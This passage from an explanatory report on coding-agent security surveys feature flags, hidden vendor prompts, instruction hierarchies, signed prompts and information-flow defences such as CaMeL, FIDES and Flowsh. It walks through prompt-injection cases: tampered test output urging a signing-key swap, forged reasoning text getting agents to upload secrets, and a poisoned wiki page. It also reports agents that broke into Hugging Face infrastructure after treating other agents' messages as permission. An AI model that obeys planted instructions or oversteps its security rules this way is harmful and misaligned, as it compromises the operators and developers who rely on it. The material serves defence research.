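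Two sessions on the same version can therefore differ. Anthropic warns that a feature may be missing from the first session after installation and appear in the next, because Claude Code fetches the flags during the first one. A flag can also affect what the model reads. On Windows machines with Git Bash, a fetched flag determines whether some users get the PowerShell tool by default. The tool comes with a description, so switching it on adds vendor text to the context even though the operator has installed nothing.

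In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the means to decode Claude Code's source. *Transparency & Trust*, y-agent's unofficial analysis of that version, found flags that could switch between three sets of instructions for summarizing a conversation. It also found a section of the system prompt reserved for experiments. Another flag let Anthropic disable the mode in which the agent runs commands without asking permission. That flag would protect operators, but it also gives the vendor control over a setting the operator chose. The analysis covers one old version, and Anthropic may have changed any of this since.

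An operator can stop Claude Code from fetching flags by setting `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK` to 1. Every flag then takes the value built into the installed version. Since 6 November 2026, operators have also been able to use `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`. Both variables leave on telemetry, the usage data that Claude Code sends to Anthropic. Setting `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` to any value, even 0, turns off telemetry and also stops the fetching.

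With a few exceptions, a value for the variable in a settings file replaces one set in the developer's shell, and a project can include its own settings file. An organisation that wants the same behaviour everywhere should use managed settings, which override both.

If flags are turned off, users lose Remote Control, messaging between sessions on different machines, and several other features. Turning them off also affects auto mode's checks on risky actions. Since November, if flags are off and Anthropic's server can't check an action, Claude Code asks the user or refuses. Previously, it fell back on a classifier built into the program. The new behavior is safer, but it could surprise a team that runs agents unattended.

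The setting also controls only one way that changes can arrive. An update can bring new prompts and default values. `DISABLE_UPDATES` blocks updates, but it would also have blocked the fix that made Claude Code verify pinned plugins. A sensible compromise is to test each version, record a sample request from it, and then release it to developers. None of these measures prevents changes on Anthropic's servers.

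A harness can make its flags easier to inspect by listing them, as Codex does. *Codex CLI Feature Flags in v0.135* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a command, `codex features list`, that prints every known flag with its current state and how finished the feature is. A similar command turns a flag on or off and saves the choice in a local configuration file. An operator can include the printed list in a review.

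### Published and recovered prompts

OpenAI publishes the source code of the Codex harness, including its prompts. Zed, an open-source code editor with a built-in agent, does the same. The public history of the code also shows who changed a prompt and when. The published prompts are templates, though, so a reader has to record a request to see them filled in.

Anthropic publishes system prompts for its chat apps, and these prompts can greatly affect the model's behaviour. According to Fable 5's system card, testers found the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the chat prompt. But the operator of a coding agent can learn very little from a chat prompt, because the model receives different instructions in each product.

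Outsiders also circulate prompts that vendors haven't released. *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* (Sankrityayan, 2026) describes a 3,826-line, near-complete copy of Fable 5's chat prompt that appeared on GitHub in June. An operator can't independently check how accurate such a copy is.

| Way of seeing the prompt | Text | Exact characters | Notice of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open harness code | Yes, as templates | Only with a recorded request | Yes, in the public history |
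| Prompt published by the vendor | Yes, for the product it covers | Not guaranteed | If the vendor publishes each revision |
| Request recorded on the operator's machine | Yes | Yes, for what leaves the machine | By comparing recordings |
| Prompt recited by the model | Uncertain | No | No |

The harness's open code and recorded requests are most useful together. The recordings show what the harness sent, and the code shows what it could send in other circumstances, such as when it detects a gateway. Neither shows text that the vendor adds on its servers.

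### The case for secrecy

Vendors have three main reasons to keep some of this text private: catching abuse, denying help to attackers and protecting trade secrets.

A vendor that explains exactly how it detects abuse makes the detection easier to evade. Someone reselling access to Claude could have avoided the date-line marker by renaming a server. Thereallo argues that any serious adversary could therefore defeat the marker, and that it would mostly catch ordinary developers with unusual setups. This probably underestimates the marker, because many resellers may never have checked for it, and catching only the careless ones can still be useful until they find out. But code that runs on other people's machines is hard to keep secret, and the marker stayed secret for only about three months. Anthropic could also have disclosed that it collected information about gateways and time zones while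 keeping its list of suspicious domains private.

Prompt text can also help attackers. Someone who knows how the harness formats its reminders can imitate one in a file. Someone with the instructions for a safety check can test attacks against it in private, as Trail of Bits did with skill scanners.

The usual reply in security engineering goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Prompts are a poor place for secrets because a determined attacker can record them with a tool like Zechner's, so secrecy mainly disadvantages operators, who have less time to recover them. The reply is less convincing for classifiers that run only on the vendor's servers, because attackers can't copy them and keeping their details private does make attacks harder. A harness that depends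 on nobody knowing the format of its reminders, however, needs a better way to mark which text is genuine.

Vendors also have a reason not to publish their prompts, because they put a lot of work into them and competitors could copy them. But an operator can read a prompt without the vendor publishing it. Claude Code's transcripts already allow this, and a vendor could show customers its server-side instructions under a confidentiality agreement. Keeping prompts secret also seems to have limited commercial value, since OpenAI publishes the prompts in its harness and competitors can record the others.

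### Hiding a rule and hiding its effect

A bank doesn't tell customers which patterns trigger its fraud checks, but it tells them when it declines a payment. The customer can then call the bank or use another card. If the bank sent a smaller sum than the customer had entered and reported success, the customer would make other decisions believing the full sum had been paid.

Fable 5's original safeguards hid both the rule and its effect. A developer could have asked an agent for code to train a model, received a deliberately weaker version and run it. If the training went badly, the developer might have spent days looking for a mistake in the data. After the reversal, Anthropic still doesn't have to reveal exactly what its classifier looks for, but the developer learns that a different model answered or that the server refused. The date-line marker hid the fact that information was leaving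 the machine. An operator also needs to know that, even if the agent's work is unaffected, for instance to comply with a company's privacy rules.

Operators would find it very hard to detect a hidden effect themselves. Suppose a vendor's change lowers the share of tasks an agent completes from 80% to 70%. An operator would need results from about 290 tasks with the change and 290 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An operator whose requests all trigger the change has no unaffected results to compare with.

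Anthropic's point about probing is still the best argument for hiding effects. If a single phrase in a 1,000-phrase request triggered a visible block, an abuser could find it in about ten attempts by testing half of the remaining text each time. Real classifiers consider more than single phrases, which makes this harder, but visible results still give abusers useful feedback. The vendor also sees the probing, so it can limit repeated attempts or suspend the account. It may also have to accept more false positives, as Anthropic did. These harm users, but a user who knows about a false positive can report it or take the task elsewhere.

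Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the danger goes well beyond Fable 5. A vendor could train a model to be honest and impartial, then alter its answers on certain subjects or for certain people while the model was in use. The vendor could limit the change to a tiny group and remove it quickly, and a government could pressure it to do so. Forethought doesn't allege that any company has done this. It also points out that Fable 5's hidden safeguards conflicted with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which says Claude should make clear any way it is failing to help.

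Forethought proposes that AI companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers under particular conditions, and that they prominently disclose any other interventions. It also suggests that companies publish a "system spec" covering the whole service, including whatever the vendor adds around the model. This would give employees a clear standard to cite if they saw a breach. Forethought admits that such pledges offer rather weak protection until third parties can verify them. For text added on a vendor's servers, verification would require some way to attest what those servers run.

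## Marking and authenticating where text came from

A harness can label each piece of text with its source before the model reads it, and a digital signature can stop anyone from altering the label unnoticed. An operator who relies on either has to keep three questions apart:

- Origin: who wrote this text?
- Integrity: has anyone changed it since?
- Entitlement: may its author give this agent this instruction?

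Suppose a publisher signs a skill that formats dates and also uploads the project's files to the publisher's server. The signature is valid, so the operator knows who published the skill and that nobody has altered it, but the skill is harmful because the publisher has no right to the files. Now suppose a developer leaves an unsigned note in the project folder telling the agent to indent with tabs. Nobody can prove who wrote the note or whether it has changed, but it is harmless and the developer was entitled to write it.

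An author may be entitled to give an agent some instructions but not others. The people who wrote a project's tests can reasonably tell an agent which test failed, but not which signing key the login module should use. An agent can also know exactly who sent a message and misjudge what the sender may authorise. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had taken messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

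### Role markers and the instruction hierarchy

The most common labels are message roles, which reach the model as special markers in its input. Vendors train models to follow a ranking of these roles, called an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks them, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user and tool. In its example, a developer tells the model to tutor a student in mathematics without giving away answers. The student asks for the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0, and the model should offer a hint about factoring instead.

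Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. The model starts with the set of all possible responses and works down through the roles. If C is the set of responses that a role's instructions accept, then:

- new set = old set ∩ C, if that leaves at least one response
- new set = old set, if it leaves none

A lower role can therefore narrow what a higher role has allowed, but the model ignores it when the two conflict.

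This rule doesn't protect an agent from a malicious instruction that doesn't conflict with the developer's request. In the running example, the developer asks the agent to fix the failing tests, and the tampered test output claims that a signing key needs replacing. An agent could do both, so a model that applied the rule literally would replace the key. OpenAI adds that a model should ignore malicious instructions in tool output, but the model first has to recognise that the instruction is malicious. Its role marker doesn't help with that, because the harmless part of the test output has the same marker.

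In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea of an instruction hierarchy, proposing to train models to rank system, user and tool messages. OpenAI later added the developer role. Early results were weak. The security researcher Johann Rehberger tested one of the first models trained this way and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary" (quoted in Willison, *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*).

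### What newer training has achieved

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts between instructions that a short program could grade. For example, a higher-priority message might tell the model never to reveal a PIN. A second model then wrote lower-priority messages meant to make it break the rule, testing and revising them. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward whenever it followed the higher-priority instruction.

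Training raised the model's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injection attacks from 44% to 100%. It also made the model's answers to ordinary requests slightly worse. They beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models on the PIN-style tasks and let them revise their attacks as they went. The bounty was usually $510 for each combination of model and task type. The testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, or 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked its answers. Only 0.4% of individual attempts against the trained model worked, but the testers made about 52 attempts per task. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack it, the attacking model's success rate kept rising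 during training.

Chen and colleagues found that earlier training sets lacked conflicts in which two messages contain entirely different tasks, and made 9,544 artificial examples. In one, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user's message is an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response wraps the user's message in tags without obeying it. Training on such examples teaches a model to treat lower-priority text as material to work on, even when it is phrased as a command.

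Chen and colleagues measured how much of its normal performance a model kept when a conflicting instruction was present. Training raised that share by 34.3 percentage points for one small open model and 19.4 for another. In one test resembling a coding agent's work, the user asked for an analysis of a code repository whose README contained an instruction to run an installation command. Before training, the model tried to run the installer. Afterwards, it summarised the repository and asked before running anything. The researchers didn't test attacks designed against the trained models, so the gains might shrink against an attacker who adapts.

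*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a finer ranking of five levels, with a separate one for each user's configuration, so the model must learn 10 pairwise priorities. All tool output still shares the bottom level, so if the agent reads both with a tool, a file that only the developer can edit ranks no higher than a stranger's web page.

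### Why a learned ranking is only a tendency

A role marker only makes some responses more likely, and other text in the context can outweigh it, whereas an operating system enforces a file's permissions regardless of what the file contains. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give a lower-priority request so much weight that it overrides the system's rule.

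Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped the same passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the markers varied, the classifier could learn to detect nothing else. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included the model's private reasoning.

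The model's reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability on average when the correct markers were in place, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in markers for user text. The model had identified its reasoning by style, and the markers made almost no difference.

An attacker who can't control the markers that show where text came from can still imitate the style of the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested this on agents with shell access that were asked to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. With an ordinary planted command, all but one of the models complied at most 2% of the time. When the page also contained text written like the model's own reasoning, the attack's success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. In related tests on harmful chat requests, rewording the forged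 reasoning in a different style while keeping the same argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The tested models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

The hierarchy also depends on the harness assigning each piece of text the right role. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that harnesses sometimes present text from a tool as a user's message. Even a model that ranks the roles perfectly will then give a stranger's words the user's priority.

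### How a signed prompt works

A digital signature lets ordinary code check a label, so a forger can't succeed just by imitating a style. The signer produces signatures with a secret private key, and anyone with the linked public key can check them. Changing one character of a signed text makes the check fail, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that the text hasn't changed since it was signed. It shows who signed the text only to the extent that the verifier knows who holds the private key, and it doesn't show whether the signer is entitled to give the model instructions.

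Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, applies signatures to the parts of a prompt:

1. The application divides the prompt into segments. It gives each one a type (instructions, content or data) and a rating (trusted, partially trusted or untrusted), and can add a source and a time.
2. It joins the segment's text to these labels in a fixed order and computes a SHA-256 hash of the result.
3. It signs the hash with its private key and encloses the segment in a tag, called a fence, that carries the labels and the signature.
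4. A gateway between the application and the model recomputes each hash and checks each signature with the public key. If one fails, the gateway rejects the entire prompt.
5. The model receives the fenced segments with rules for reading them. One rule is never to treat anything in an untrusted fence as an instruction.

The application also signs the untrusted segments. Its signature on a stranger's restaurant review shows that the application rated the text untrusted, not who wrote it. The signature protects the rating from tampering, but whether the rating is correct depends on the code that assigns it. If a harness mistakenly rated every AGENTS.md file as trusted, the signatures on those files would still be valid.

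Peh tested fences in October 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models scored restaurant reviews, some of which ended with an instruction, disguised as a system note, to give a score of 100. Without fences, 260 of 300 attacks succeeded, but none did once the models had fences and the rules for reading them. Creating and checking the fences took about 2 milliseconds per request.

That result doesn't show that the signatures helped. The models can't check signatures, so they resisted the false notes because of the labels and the rules. Unsigned tags with the same rules might have done equally well, but Peh didn't test them. Even if the 300 attempts had been independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 1%. They all used the same basic trick, so they are weaker evidence than 300 independent attempts would be.

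The signatures matter when an attacker tries to forge a fence. In Peh's one test of this, a review contained text that closed its own fence and opened a false one marked as trusted. The gateway found the invalid signature and rejected the prompt. An attacker could exploit this rejection to stop an agent from working, since a false fence on any page it reads would block the whole prompt. Peh leaves such attacks out of scope and didn't test instructions hidden in retrieved documents, which are the main danger for a coding agent.

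*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar scheme that puts short hashes in the tags around each input. A hash can show where text came from only if computing it requires a secret key, because anyone can compute an ordinary hash of their own text. The scheme also includes security rules that the model has to interpret and follow, and the paper reports no tests.

Anthropic already uses signatures for a narrower purpose. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), it signs Claude's reasoning blocks so that its servers can verify them when a harness sends them back. This stops someone from inserting a forged block, but it wouldn't stop the attack that Ye and colleagues tested, because the imitation reasoning arrived on a web page and didn't need a signature.

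### Authenticated prompts

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, use signatures to limit what an agent can do, so their scheme depends less on the model's cooperation. An authenticated prompt has five parts:

P = (text, identifier, parent, policy, signature)

The text is the instruction, and the identifier distinguishes it from others. The parent is the prompt that led to it. The policy lists what the agent may and may not use, and conditions such as "read only". The signature covers a hash of the other parts and some further details.

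The user's request becomes the first prompt, or root. Whenever the agent turns a request into a smaller step, it creates a derived prompt whose policy combines the parent's with those of the tool and the organisation:

- allowed = parent's allowed ∩ tool's allowed ∩ organisation's allowed
- denied = parent's denied ∪ tool's denied ∪ organisation's denied

The intersection can't contain anything the parent's list didn't, and the union can't drop anything the parent denied, so each step the agent derives can only keep the existing restrictions or add to them. Before a tool runs, a separate program called a policy enforcement point checks the signature on the call and recomputes the policy. It refuses anything that is on the denied list or missing from the allowed list.

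Suppose the developer's request lets the agent edit anything in the project, but the organisation denies changes to `src/auth/`. A false note in the tampered test output leads the agent to derive a prompt to replace the signing key. The developer's request alone would allow that edit, but the derived prompt also inherits the organisation's denial, so the enforcement point blocks it, however convincing the note was.

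The signature would be valid in both cases, because the agent signs derived prompts with its own key, even when an attacker has misled it. The signature shows which agent produced the step and which request it descends from, but not whether the user wanted it. Rajagopalan and Rao accept that the scheme can't prevent misuse of legitimate permissions, and call writing policies its biggest limitation. Their example policies, for instance, block access to any file with "credential" in its name, which wouldn't protect a file called `keys.py`.

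An optional check uses a model to score how far a step has drifted from the original request. This might catch the key replacement, but it relies on the kind of judgement that signatures were meant to avoid.

The enforcement point can check a file named in a tool call against a policy, but a shell command such as `pytest` runs code that may open files not named in the command. A policy on tool calls can't control access to those files unless something also restricts the running program.

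Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack across six categories, with no false alarms. They describe one representative attack for each category. If they ran each attack only once, a defence that stops 61% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of stopping all six. The categories also assume that nobody has compromised the registry of public keys.

*HDP* (2026) proposes signed tokens that record which person delegated a task to an agent. The tokens are meant to provide accountability, and the paper acknowledges that they don't stop a model from following planted text. Such a record would help an operator investigate an incident.

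### Signing the steps in advance

If the agent can sign a bad step, one remedy is to keep the signing key away from it. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow whose steps a member of staff approves before it begins. Each step names a tool and limits its arguments, for example to a fixed web address or a list of permitted recipients.

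The staff member's software builds the signed list from the last step to the first. It marks the last step as the end, then adds to each earlier step a hash of the step after it. It signs the hash of the first step together with the number of steps. One signature covers the whole sequence because changing any step would alter the hashes before it. While the agent works, a separate controller releases one step at a time and allows a tool call only if it matches the current step.

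A planted instruction can still mislead the model, but the model can't add a step or send a payment to someone who isn't on the list. Weng and colleagues report that attacks almost never succeeded in their tests, which included the standard prompt injection benchmark AgentDojo and attacks adapted to the defence.

The scheme suits routine office work such as preparing a quarterly report. Weng and colleagues place coding assistants outside its scope. For example, a developer who asks an assistant to fix failing tests doesn't yet know which test is failing or which file is at fault, so they can't sign the edits in advance. Signing each edit as it came up would mean approving every command.

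### Labelling the context of the failing tests

The table applies the three questions to the main pieces of text in the Codex session from the running example.

| Text | Role | Who wrote it? | How could someone check it for changes? | What may its author decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message added by OpenAI's server | System | OpenAI | The operator can't, because it never reaches their machine | General rules for the model |
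| Standing instructions in the developer's configuration | Developer | The developer, unless someone else edited the file | Compare a hash with the approved version | Rules for this developer's sessions |
| AGENTS.md | User | Any contributor | Compare a hash with the reviewed version | Project conventions, once someone entitled has approved them |
| "fix the failing tests" | User | The developer | The harness receives it directly | The task |
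| Genuine test results | Tool | Authors of the tests and the packages they use | The harness can sign the output it captured | Nothing, though they can report what happened |
| False note about the signing key | Tool | Whoever tampered with the test file | The same signature covers it | Nothing |

AGENTS.md shares a role with the developer's request, as CLAUDE.md does in Claude Code. A harness could separate them with a more specific label.

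The genuine results and the false note are harder to separate because they come from the same command and arrive in the same message, so any signature on that message covers both. The signature would show that `pytest` printed this output and that nobody changed it afterwards. It would not show that the attacker had already changed the file that the tests loaded.

Refusing unsigned text wouldn't help either. The agent has to read the output to fix the tests, and signing that output wouldn't make it an instruction from the developer.

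### When signed text points to unsigned text

An author who is entitled to instruct the agent can unintentionally extend that entitlement to others. Suppose the project's lead adds an instruction to AGENTS.md to follow the steps on the team's wiki if a test fails because of an expired key, then signs the file. Anyone in the company can edit the wiki, and an attacker who has taken over a contractor's account changes the page to include an instruction to put the attacker's value in `src/auth/keys.py`.

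When a test fails, the harness verifies the lead's signature, and the agent opens the page. The signed line is hers and unaltered, and she is entitled to decide how the team replaces keys, but the attacker's page determines what the agent does.

The instruction hierarchy doesn't prevent this. The page arrives as tool output, the lowest priority level, but a higher-priority message has told the model to follow it. The page and the message don't conflict, so even a model that ranks them perfectly should carry out the attacker's steps.

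With Prompt Fencing, the page stays untrusted, because Peh specifies that ratings don't carry over from one fence to another. The lead's trusted instruction to follow the page then conflicts with the rule against following anything untrusted. The model can obey the rule and fail to do what the lead asked, or obey the lead and let the attacker succeed. Peh's tests didn't include this case.

With authenticated prompts, the agent derives a step that replaces the key, signs that step and passes on the lead's policy. The enforcement point blocks the step only if the policy forbids changes to that file. But the lead wants the agent to replace expired keys, so any policy that allows this also allows the agent to write the attacker's value.

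Pinning the page by its hash would close the gap, but the lead would have to sign the line again after every edit to the page. If the page has to change often, she can instead limit what the agent takes from it. For example, the signed line could let the page supply only the name of a key, and the harness could accept only names already in the company's secret store. An attacker who edited the page could still make the agent choose the wrong key from the store, which might break the login module, but couldn't introduce a key of their own.

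## Tracing which text influenced a command

Role markers and signatures can record where a text came from, but an operator has to trace the text's influence to find out what it did. In the wiki example, the attacker's page would still determine which key the agent installed even if the harness recorded who wrote every line in the context.

A piece of text influenced a command if replacing the text with neutral filler would have led the agent to issue a different command or none. Unlike a text's origin, its influence can differ from one command to the next. An agent might read a web page at the start of a session and then run fifty commands, only one of which depended on the page.

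*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines influence in much this way, distinguishing text that reaches a command's arguments, perhaps reworded, from text that only changes which command the agent chooses. The false note about the signing key reaches the arguments, because the attacker's value ends up in the edit to `src/auth/keys.py`. Suppose the attacker had instead written in the test output that the failures came from "leftovers from earlier runs". The agent might respond with `git clean -fd`, which deletes files and folders that aren't under version control, including any new work the developer hasn't yet added. None of the attacker's words appear in that command, so searching the command for those words would find nothing.

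Influence isn't a sign of an attack, because genuine test results influence the correct repair and the developer wants them to. It also doesn't show that an action was justified. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a tool's output can lead to a decision without supporting it, as the false note does.

### How labels spread

Information-flow control is a technique from the 1970s for tracking influence with labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents:

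1. The harness labels each input as trusted or untrusted.
2. Anything made from several inputs takes the least trusted label among them.
3. Before a sensitive action, the harness checks the labels against a policy. If they don't satisfy it, the harness blocks the action or asks the user.

When a model proposes a command, its input is the entire context. Ordinary code can't determine which parts the model used, so the safe assumption is that it used all of them:

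label of command = trusted, if every message in the context is trusted; untrusted otherwise

A second label can track secrecy by listing who may read each value. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text made from both. A harness can then allow the agent to send data if every recipient may read it, or if the decision to send it came from a trusted context.

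The table applies the trust labels to the failing tests. It assumes that the developer has reviewed AGENTS.md and that the policy allows the agent to read files at any time but to run programs or edit files only from a trusted context.

| Proposed action | Context when the model proposes it | Allowed without approval? | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run `pytest` | Trusted: the developer's request and the reviewed AGENTS.md | Yes | Untrusted, because it now includes test output |
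| Read the login module | Untrusted | Yes | Untrusted |
| Correct a real mistake in the login module | Untrusted | No | Untrusted |
| Replace the signing key, as the false note demands | Untrusted | No | Untrusted |
| Run `pytest` again | Untrusted | No | Untrusted |

The policy stops both the attack and the repair. Adding text can never make the context trusted again, so once one untrusted file enters it, the policy treats every later command as untrusted. If nobody had reviewed AGENTS.md, the context would have started out untrusted and even the first test run would have needed approval.

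In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) tested labelling on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 shell tasks. Their simple version treated all shell and file output as untrusted and required approval for every shell command. With nobody to approve commands, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol completed 21.3% of its runs, compared with 77.9% with no defence. When a simulated user approved every harmless request, it completed 67.8%, but needed 9.4 approvals for each completed task.

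### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Simple labelling has such large drawbacks because the model that plans the work also reads the untrusted text. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives these jobs to separate models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the design. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, a quarantined model with no tools reads the text and returns a value. Each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks a policy before every tool call.

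Suppose the developer asks an agent to run the tests and send a summary to the team's lead. The privileged model could write:

```
output = run("pytest")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these results", output)
send(to=lead, text=summary)
```

A planted instruction in the test output could make the summary false. It couldn't add a fourth line to the program or change the recipient, because the program was complete before either model received the output.

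FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model keep making decisions as results come in. When a tool returns something less trusted than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the context stays trusted. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it and accept an untrusted context from then on. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, identify this last option as the main difference from CaMeL, whose plan can't depend on what the tools return.

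FIDES can also limit the form of the quarantined model's answer. For example, if the planner needs to know whether any of three emails asks for a meeting, FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no. A policy can let that answer into a trusted context because one bit can't carry a planted instruction, though an attacker could still make the answer wrong.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. There were 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent with no checks, and none against either simple labelling or FIDES with policy checks on. The table shows how many tasks each completed when not under attack.

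| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Simple labelling | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Hiding text in variables recovered about a fifth of the performance lost to simple labelling. The exception was travel, where simple labelling lost nothing because the policy allowed many actions from an untrusted context as long as no secrets leaked. GPT-4o also struggled to use FIDES's variables correctly there. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used them better and raised FIDES's score on travel to 68%. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from designs like CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30% on AgentDojo. They add that the usual comparison is harsh, because it counts a task as failed if it needs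 even one approval, while the undefended agent can act without restriction.

One banking task shows how an outsider can influence an agent despite the labels. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's description but left the amount visible, since the test's labels marked amounts as trusted. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. Costa and colleagues note that this broke no rule. But whoever makes a payment chooses its amount, so a stranger could have triggered the change just by making a large payment.

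### Coding tasks that resist separation

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of actions would complete it whatever the tools return. Sending the lead a summary of the test results is an example. In a data-dependent task, the right next step depends on what the tools return. In AgentDojo, 5% of the office tasks are data-dependent, compared with more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

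Much ordinary coding is also data-dependent. When an agent fixes failing tests, for example, the test output determines which file it should edit. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly concludes that an assistant with a shell will have difficulty committing to a fixed set of commands if the choice of command depends on earlier results. Even a short list of approved commands can be dangerous. An assistant limited to `find` and `mv`, which search for and move files, could still locate sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

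Some tasks are harder still because the untrusted text contains the steps the agent must follow. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this problem in both text-based versions of the two-model design. Setting up an unfamiliar project from its README and reproducing a bug from a stranger's report are both tasks of this kind. An agent couldn't do them if it never let the text determine its actions.

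In the failing-tests task, a quarantined model could pick the failing test from a list the harness already holds, which limits what an attacker can do. But a model also has to write the repair, which requires reading the code and the error. If the quarantined model writes it, the planner can save the repair to a file without seeing it, and the false note may have influenced every line. Separation protects the choice of tool and recipient, which matters most when an agent sends email or money, but a coding agent can do as much harm through what it writes in a file it was right to edit.

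Plans that contain choices have a further weakness. Suppose the privileged model writes a program that reinstalls the project's packages if the test output shows that one is missing, and otherwise stops. An attacker who controls that output can't add a step but can choose which of the two actions runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this branch steering. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyzes a branching plan and concludes that labels aren't enough for every plan if they follow data but not the choices made from it.

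Kolluri and colleagues suggest asking the user to endorse a text when the agent needs to open it. If an email lists ten jobs that each require a sensitive action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions, and the agent can then treat the email as trusted. On AgentDojo, their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES. However, the safety of endorsement depends on how carefully the user reviews the text. A developer who endorsed the tampered test output after a glance would have turned the attacker's note into a trusted instruction.

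### Labels that follow a shell command

CaMeL and FIDES check a tool call before it runs, but the text of a shell command such as `pytest` often doesn't reveal what the command will do.

Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues designed, watches the command as it runs. It records which files the command opens and which servers it contacts, then combines their labels:

label of the command's effects = least trusted of (context, files opened, servers contacted)

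Flowsh holds the command's file changes in a temporary layer and applies them only if the policy allows it or the user approves. It checks network requests before they leave, because nobody can take back data that a server has received. It also stores each file's label with the file, where the agent's commands can't change it, so an untrusted download is still labeled untrusted when the agent opens it in a later session.

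On Terminal-Bench, the agent completed 61.8% of its runs with Flowsh and no approvals, about three times the rate with simple labelling. With the simulated user, both methods completed 67.8%, but Flowsh needed only 0.4 approvals per completed task. Kim and colleagues also tested attacks on a separate set of office and coding tasks, and assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after reading the planted text. With no approvals, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks in which the model read that text. Flowsh slowed completed tasks by 17% to 34%.

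These results depend on how data is labeled and on the policy. For Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues marked the task's files and the public package repositories as trusted, so most commands involved no untrusted input. Bouras and colleagues would mark a project's files as untrusted. In the office and coding tasks, which had a greater mix of trusted and untrusted data, Flowsh without approvals completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data but 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Flowsh also gives each web server a single label, so everything on GitHub gets the same label, whether a colleague or a stranger wrote it.

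The policy in these tests let untrusted text influence any file in the task's folder, apart from a few protected ones such as Git hooks. Without this, the agent could hardly write code. But the signing key in the running example is an ordinary source file in the project folder, so Flowsh would let the agent change it because of the false note. To prevent this, the operator would have to add `src/auth/keys.py` to the protected files before the attack.

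### Reconstructing influence from a log

A tracing tool can wait until a session is over and work out which texts shaped each command. NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues built, does this from the agent's log. It links every tool call to the text that came before it, and when the agent saves something to memory, it stores the source labels with the note. A command can therefore lead back to a web page that the agent read in a different session several days earlier. For each sensitive command, NeuroTaint tests the possible sources in order:

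1. It looks for a unique code that it attached to the source when the agent read it.
2. It measures how much wording the source and the command share.
3. It compares their meanings, using the whole source and then smaller pieces of it.
4. If it has found no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have issued the same command with the source replaced by neutral text.

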